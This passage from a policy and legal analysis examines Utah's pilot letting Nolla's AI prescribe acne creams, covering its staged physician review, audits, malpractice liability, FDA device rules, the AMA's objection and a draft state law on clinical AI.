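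The extra reviews of escalations and side effects will catch many problems that the sample misses, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem. If the AI confidently mistakes rosacea for acne and the cream causes no noticeable side effects, the case may not get an extra review. The patient might cancel her $4.99 subscription, and her case would look the same as that of a patient whose skin had cleared.

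The sample also has to be random. Legion's contract terms call for randomized sampling, while Nolla's post, as quoted, mentions only a 10% sample. Nolla could make the sample more useful by keeping a randomly selected portion and adding cases where errors are more likely, such as those involving scores near the severity limit, older patients, poor photographs or early cancellations.

### Reports, outside evaluators and the power to stop

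The Office's director told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports cover patients served and outcomes observed. Legion's reports also have to include how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients. Nolla's contract has its own reporting section, and the state will need at least as much detail from Nolla to apply the 95% target. A list of the disagreements would be more helpful, because the percentage doesn't distinguish a dispute about the strength of tretinoin from a missed case of rosacea.

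The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla provides for outside auditors, who could make the state less dependent on the company's account. Stevens reported that the October pilots launched with outside evaluators, whereas Doctronic's independent review began well after its launch. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment. Both systems may be among the evaluators.

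Outside dermatologists could diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's answer. That would be a better check than recalculating Nolla's percentages, which would add little. It would be difficult, though, because auditors get de-identified data, which limits the photographs they can use and prevents them from contacting patients. But the contract lets Nolla share data with someone the patient has explicitly chosen. If 50 patients agreed to an independent examination, the state would have some evidence on whether they really had acne, although the sample would be small and volunteers may differ from other patients.

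The state's most practical power is its written approval, which a company needs to move from one stage to the next. If officials do nothing, physicians keep checking every case. A company that wants less oversight has to persuade the Office, and Doctronic's long first phase suggests that approval isn't automatic.

That protection ends when stage three begins, because there is no next stage to withhold. Nolla describes the 95% and zero-harm targets as conditions for advancing. The company hasn't said publicly that a serious injury or a falling agreement rate in stage three would bring back prior review. The Office can end the agreement at any time, but that would stop the service for every patient, and officials may hesitate to do it over an ambiguous drop in a small sample. They also can't tighten the review schedule alone, since all parties must sign a change to the proposal, though they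 could threaten to end the agreement to get Nolla's signature.

The Office's main reason for not suspending Doctronic was that a physician reviewed every renewal. That reason won't apply to Nolla in stage three. With an automatic rule, such as a return to prior review after any serious harm from treatment, the Office wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and closing the pilot.

### Which stage has Nolla reached?

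As of 5 December 2026, neither Nolla nor the state had announced a move to stage two. If the pilot began on 5 October, then under the minimum duration for each stage, stage two could have begun as early as 2 November, and stage three can begin no earlier than 28 December. A physician should therefore still be reviewing every case, before or after the prescription goes out.

If Nolla advances as quickly as the rules permit, stage three could last about 40 weeks, more than three-quarters of the one-year pilot. Most of the AI's prescriptions might then be issued in the stage with the least physician review. If Nolla moves as slowly as Doctronic, the year could end before the AI has issued many prescriptions on its own.

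## Who answers for the AI's prescriptions, and does federal law allow them?

Every Nolla prescription names a licensed physician as the prescriber, even if no physician has looked at the case, and Nolla's contract bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes. It is unsettled whether federal law allows these prescriptions. Nolla's legal position is less certain than Doctronic's because its AI analyzes photos of patients' faces to choose a treatment, which probably makes it a medical device.

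### Whose name is on the prescription?

Prescriptions from Utah's AI pilots reach the pharmacist under a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that each one goes out under the license and National Provider Identifier of an overseeing physician, the "prescriber of record". Pharmacies and insurers use the identifier, a ten-digit number, to tell clinicians apart.

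Nolla's prescriptions carry a physician's name in all three stages, including the third, in which most cases will never get a physician's review.

Doctronic's prescriptions work the same way. The FAQ describes a physician as approving every renewal, either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". On this view, a physician who approves the AI's rules has approved every renewal that follows from them. Doctronic doesn't seem to have needed this argument yet. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner still authorized every request. If the report was current, the state had also let the pilot run past its original end date in October.

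Once physicians stop approving each renewal, the prescriber named on it gets unusual protection. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, the Division of Professional Licensing won't discipline a clinician whose only role is to be named on the renewal. The FAQ promises "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but the state has agreed not to hold that practitioner accountable through her license. A patient could still sue her, because this protection binds only the Division.

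Nolla's regulatory relief is in Schedule A of its contract and covers only the service described in its proposal. If the schedule follows Doctronic's, the Division has promised not to treat the AI's prescribing as unlicensed practice and not to discipline physicians whose only role is to have their names on the prescriptions. Protecting those physicians would be a larger concession by the Division in Nolla's case, because Doctronic's physician is named on prescriptions for drugs that another clinician chose, while Nolla's would be named on prescriptions for conditions that no human had diagnosed.

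### What Nolla can't disclaim

Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids terms of service that "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla also had to submit its user terms to the Office before launch. The Office had recently found a low cap on damages in Doctronic's terms, which gave it a reason to insist on this.

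The ban doesn't mention purely financial losses, such as the price of a useless cream, or arbitration, which many apps require in place of a lawsuit. An arbitration clause leaves the company's liability intact but moves the dispute to a private forum, where other patients may never hear of it. Nolla could argue that such a clause doesn't "restrict" its liability, though a patient could dispute that.

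Nolla's contract also preserves patients' right to sue, but its wording is narrower than that of Doctronic's contract, which leaves intact the remedies of "any individual harmed" by its AI. Nolla's preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", under laws the agreement doesn't waive, and makes an exception for the relief it grants.

Nolla would probably lose if it argued that the word "physically" in the agreement rules out a patient's lawsuit over leaked photographs. Preserving one group's rights doesn't cancel anyone else's, and another clause keeps Nolla subject to every law the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The exception for the relief could matter more, because a patient may not get far by arguing that Nolla was negligent for breaking a licensing rule the state has suspended. She would have to show that the care itself was poor.

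A patient who wins a lawsuit may still collect little if the company can't pay. According to the FAQ, each company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure itself, before it enrolls a patient. Self-insurance protects patients less when the company is young. Nolla announced $4.5 million in funding in 2025, and one severe injury could cost more than that. It isn't clear whether Nolla bought insurance or insured itself.

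Doctronic's contract also protects the state by requiring the company to cover claims against the Office or the Division that arise from its work in the pilot.

### What would a malpractice claim look like?

Suppose a 60-year-old man uses Nolla Derm in stage three for a bump on his nose. The AI scores it as mild acne and prescribes a cream. At his check-ins, he reports that the bump looks a little better. Eight months later, a dermatologist diagnoses a basal cell carcinoma, which now needs more extensive surgery.

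To win a malpractice case, a patient normally has to prove that a clinician owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a careful colleague, and injured him as a result. The physician named on an AI's prescription could argue that she owed no duty to a patient she didn't know existed, but her name on the prescription would be good evidence against her. The patient could also claim that she approved an unsafe protocol or supervised the AI carelessly.

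He would almost certainly sue Nolla too, either for providing poor medical care or for supplying a defective product. The choice matters because Utah generally caps compensation for pain and suffering at $450,000 in claims against health care providers, and a panel reviews most of these claims before they go to court. If a court considered Nolla a software seller rather than a provider, those rules might not apply. But the man might then have to persuade the court that software counts as a product, a question courts haven't settled.

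The patient would have better evidence than usual in one respect. After an office visit, a court often has only the clinician's notes. Here, a dermatologist could look at the same five pictures and the same answers, and testify whether a careful clinician would have prescribed the cream. That works only if Nolla keeps the pictures and the patient can get them. Doctronic's contract excuses its AI from creating and keeping medical records for patients, and the same exemption for Nolla could deprive the patient of his best evidence.

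If the mistake happened in stage one, the jury would also have to judge the physicians who approved the prescription. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

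Nolla's reviewers could conclude from this experiment that a jury may judge a physician more harshly for wrongly overruling an AI than for making the same mistake without one. That gives them another reason to agree with the AI. The experiment also suggests that an AI's error rate can affect a verdict, and Nolla has published very little about how often its AI is wrong.

Most harm from acne creams is too minor for a malpractice suit. Few lawyers would take a case over three weeks of burning skin, because the expert witnesses would cost more than the patient could win. Malpractice law therefore mainly protects against rare, serious injuries. For lesser ones, the FAQ directs patients to the Office for concerns about a pilot, the Division of Professional Licensing for a practitioner's conduct, and the Division of Consumer Protection for deceptive business practices. If Nolla's named prescribers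 have the same protection as Doctronic's, a complaint about one of them to the licensing division may have no effect.

### Does federal drug law accept the prescription?

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, made this point about Nolla to ASCO AI in Oncology, and nobody seems to dispute it. Nolla's contract leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes Doctronic's pilot as letting an AI "legally issue" refills under its agreement, but the agreement can make them legal only under state law.

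Gerke asked whether an AI tool may prescribe an acne drug at all, or whether only licensed human physicians may. The case against Nolla has three premises:

1. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets pharmacies dispense prescription-only drugs only if a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed them.
2. Nolla's AI has no license.
3. In stages two and three, the AI is what issues the prescription.

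If all three are true, the pharmacy is dispensing the drug without a valid prescription, which the Act treats as misbranding.

The first premise holds for tretinoin and clindamycin but doesn't apply to benzoyl peroxide or low-strength adapalene, which Nolla could recommend without prescribing anything. The second premise also holds. States decide who gets a license, so Utah could perhaps create one for AI systems someday, but the FAQ says the current agreements don't license AI companies to practice.

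Utah would contest the third premise. In the state's view, the physician issues the prescription through the protocol, and the AI only applies it. Standing orders provide some precedent, since they let a pharmacist give a vaccine or the overdose drug naloxone to someone the ordering physician has never met. But a pharmacist or nurse carries out a standing order and can refuse if something looks wrong. With Nolla, no licensed person considers the patient until the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and the pharmacist doesn't see the patient's photographs. Giving a vaccine also doesn't require a diagnosis.

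The state's view is also hard to reconcile with its own contracts. If a physician issues every prescription, it isn't obvious why the companies need relief from the rule against unlicensed practice. Doctronic's contract allows the company to authorize the renewal "using its artificial intelligence technology" and doesn't attribute the decision to a physician. The main concern in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by another law firm, Dinsmore, is that Doctronic's system is practicing medicine by making clinical judgments and prescribing. Utah can answer that the relief is only a precaution, but its position works best if the AI is the prescriber under state law and the physician is the prescriber under federal law.

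Congress could settle whether AI may prescribe by passing the Healthy Technology Act, a House bill introduced in January 2025. It would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill is weak evidence that current law doesn't allow AI prescribers, because legislators also write bills to confirm what they think the law already allows, but a court might still read it that way. Nolla would have trouble qualifying under the bill because it has Utah's permission but no publicly known permission from the FDA.

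Renewals raise the same problem. In May, Public Citizen backed suspending AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and other issues. The pilots avoid another set of federal rules by excluding controlled substances, for which prescribers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

### Is Nolla's AI a medical device?

Gerke also asks whether the system is a medical device and, if it is, whether the FDA has to review it before the company can offer it. If that review is required, Gerke asks whether Nolla got the FDA's permission before the pilot started.

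The federal definition of a medical device is broad enough to include software intended to diagnose or treat a disease, and a company's own claims are important evidence of what it intends. An app that examines customers' pores to sell them cleanser can fall outside the definition. Nolla Derm offers to diagnose acne and prescribe drugs for it, so it easily meets the definition.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions, and the two Utah systems compare roughly like this:

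| Condition | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyze medical images | Probably met; the AI reads a photo of a label | Not met; the AI reads a face scan |
| It works with medical information about the patient | Met | Met for the questionnaire |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Met only during prior review | Met only during prior review |
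| The professional can check the reasons for its advice | Possibly met during prior review | Possibly met during prior review |

A product that misses one condition loses the exemption. Nolla's AI therefore seems to fall outside it even in stage one, when two physicians approve every prescription. Taking the pictures with an ordinary phone doesn't change this, because the FDA's guidance counts dermatology pictures taken for a medical purpose as medical images. Doctronic has a reasonable argument for the exemption as long as physicians approve each renewal. Once they stop, its AI will no longer be supporting a professional's decision.

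Nolla's position is also harder because it can't describe what its AI does without mentioning diagnosis, whereas Doctronic can say its AI checks whether a clinician's earlier choice still suits the patient.

Many low-risk devices are exempt from FDA review. Moderate-risk devices usually need clearance, which a company gets by showing that its product is similar to one already on the market. The FDA has a separate process, called De Novo, for new types of low- to moderate-risk devices.

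The closest precedent is probably IDx-DR, which went through the FDA's De Novo process in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. The company tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, and it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. IDx-DR only refers patients to an eye specialist, whereas Nolla's AI also treats its patients. But missed eye disease can cause blindness, and missed rosacea usually can't cause comparable harm, so the FDA could reasonably ask Nolla for less evidence.

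Nolla doesn't appear to have announced any FDA authorization. The "regulatory approval" that ASCO AI in Oncology reported refers to Utah's agreement with the company.

One of Nolla's two plausible defenses is that states regulate medical practice while the FDA regulates products, so an AI that practices medicine is for the state to regulate. This defense is open to challenge because federal law protects a licensed practitioner's freedom to use devices, and Utah itself denies that the AI is a licensed practitioner. A physician's freedom to use an app also doesn't determine whether the company may market it.

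The better defense is that the FDA often chooses not to enforce the device rules against low-risk software. Acne creams are mild, and the agency already lets adults buy some of them without a prescription. But declining to enforce the rules doesn't authorize the software, and the FDA can change its mind. A company that hopes to use its AI in other states and for other diseases would need a more secure legal basis.

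The state gives assurances in its FAQ that the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority and that the Office coordinates with "federal partners", but it doesn't address whether Nolla complies with the device rules. Nolla's contract lets the Office ask for copies of any federal permits, so the Office could find out whether the company has one and publish the answer.

### What has the FDA signaled?

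The FDA doesn't seem to have taken a public position on Nolla. In January 2026, it relaxed its guidance on decision support software, including for some products that give a clinician a single recommendation instead of several options. The change helps companies whose software advises clinicians, but it does little for companies whose AI reads images or whose AI prescribes before a clinician has reviewed the case.

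In December 2024, the FDA finalized a rule that lets manufacturers sell a drug without a prescription if the buyer first meets an extra condition, such as passing a questionnaire in an app. The rule shows that the agency is willing to let software help decide who may take a drug. But the manufacturer must first show the FDA that ordinary people can use the process correctly, and the approval covers one specific product. If a company wanted an app to give adults access to tretinoin without a physician, this route would be more cautious but slower than a 12-month contract with Utah.

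Other parts of the federal government are becoming more permissive. According to Nonalgorithmic, from 28 December certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself. Neither would change who counts as a licensed practitioner or what counts as a medical device.

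Meanwhile, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, Tanner reported, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told a conference that hospitals should expect a "patchwork" of rules for the next one to two years. Utah's contract helps Nolla only in Utah, but an FDA decision that the company's AI is a device would apply in all 50 states.

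### The American Medical Association's objection

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' association, argued that tools like Nolla's shouldn't practice medicine autonomously, according to the news summary that Responsibility2nd reposted. The Association followed up that month with a governance framework for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as give advice (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

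Whyte objects to the AI's autonomy, so the objection applies even to mild drugs like acne creams. It deserves to be taken seriously partly because a physician who keeps making bad decisions can lose her license, and nothing quite like that can happen to software. The Association also has a professional interest, because AI prescribing could take work away from its members, and it has long opposed letting nurse practitioners and pharmacists prescribe more independently. Its arguments should therefore be checked carefully, but that interest doesn't justify dismissing them.

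Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told ASCO AI in Oncology that AI matters most when people get care they "otherwise would not receive". Wenus is comparing the AI with no treatment, while Whyte seems to be comparing it with a physician. The right comparison depends on the patient, and Nolla hasn't published figures on how many of its users would have gone without care.

The state answers that no pilot "launches without direct human oversight". That is true, but Whyte's objection is mostly about what happens after launch. The FAQ also promises that when an AI helps with diagnosis, a clinician reviews its work "before it changes anyone's care". That can't be true of Nolla's second stage, in which a patient may use the cream for days before a physician sees her case.

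Under a rule in the FAQ that Nolla's own description of the stages leaves out, a company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI's independent prescribing then stops immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. When a patient is injured, however, the rule takes effect only after someone connects the injury to the prescription.

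### How would Utah's draft law treat Nolla?

The 24 November draft, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", has no legal force, and the Office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's summary gives the main provisions, which lawmakers may well change.

The draft's most demanding idea is its test of meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches her, with the authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

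- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs
- a review that comes once the patient already has the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician doesn't intervene
- a review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case

By this test, two of Nolla's three stages have no meaningful review, and stage one would pass only if its physicians had enough time and good enough pictures. If they approved each case in 20 seconds, their prior review might not count as meaningful.

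The draft's three classes fit Nolla's stages fairly well:

| Nolla's stage | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One | Assistive | The AI proposes, and nothing happens until a licensed provider decides |
| Two | Directive | The AI acts first under a written protocol, and a physician reviews every case later |
| Three | Integrated autonomous, for most prescriptions | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews about one case in ten |

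Read literally, the definitions could put stage two in either class. The integrated autonomous class covers systems that act without meaningful review, and a physician's later check doesn't count as meaningful review. The legislature should probably fix this overlap, but it wouldn't affect whether Nolla could operate, because both classes would be legal only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which Nolla already has.

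The liability rules would change more. The draft presumes that a clinician who relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. In stage one, this would protect a physician who approved a cream for a patient whose rosacea was invisible in the scan. The patient could defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption wouldn't protect Nolla, which could still be challenged over how it configured and monitored the system.

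From stage two on, whoever controls the system would count as a health care provider and could be sued for malpractice. The draft's definition of control covers the developer and any other party that can launch, set up, steer, restrict or switch off the system. Each of them could owe a patient the full damages, and no agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability.

This would remove much of the difficulty for the man with the carcinoma. He could sue Nolla as a provider, without having to show that its software is a product or that the named physician had a relationship with him. If Nolla's AI runs on another company's model, that company might count as a developer and also be liable for the full amount, which could make AI companies wary of supplying models for prescribing. A physician who wrote the treatment protocol might also count as a controller. Being treated as a provider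 might also help Nolla by bringing it under Utah's cap on compensation for pain and suffering.

If the legislature passed the draft in its 2027 session, the rules could change about five months before Nolla's pilot ends, since new Utah laws usually take effect in early May. Nolla's contract lets the Office require an amendment when a change in the law affects the agreement.
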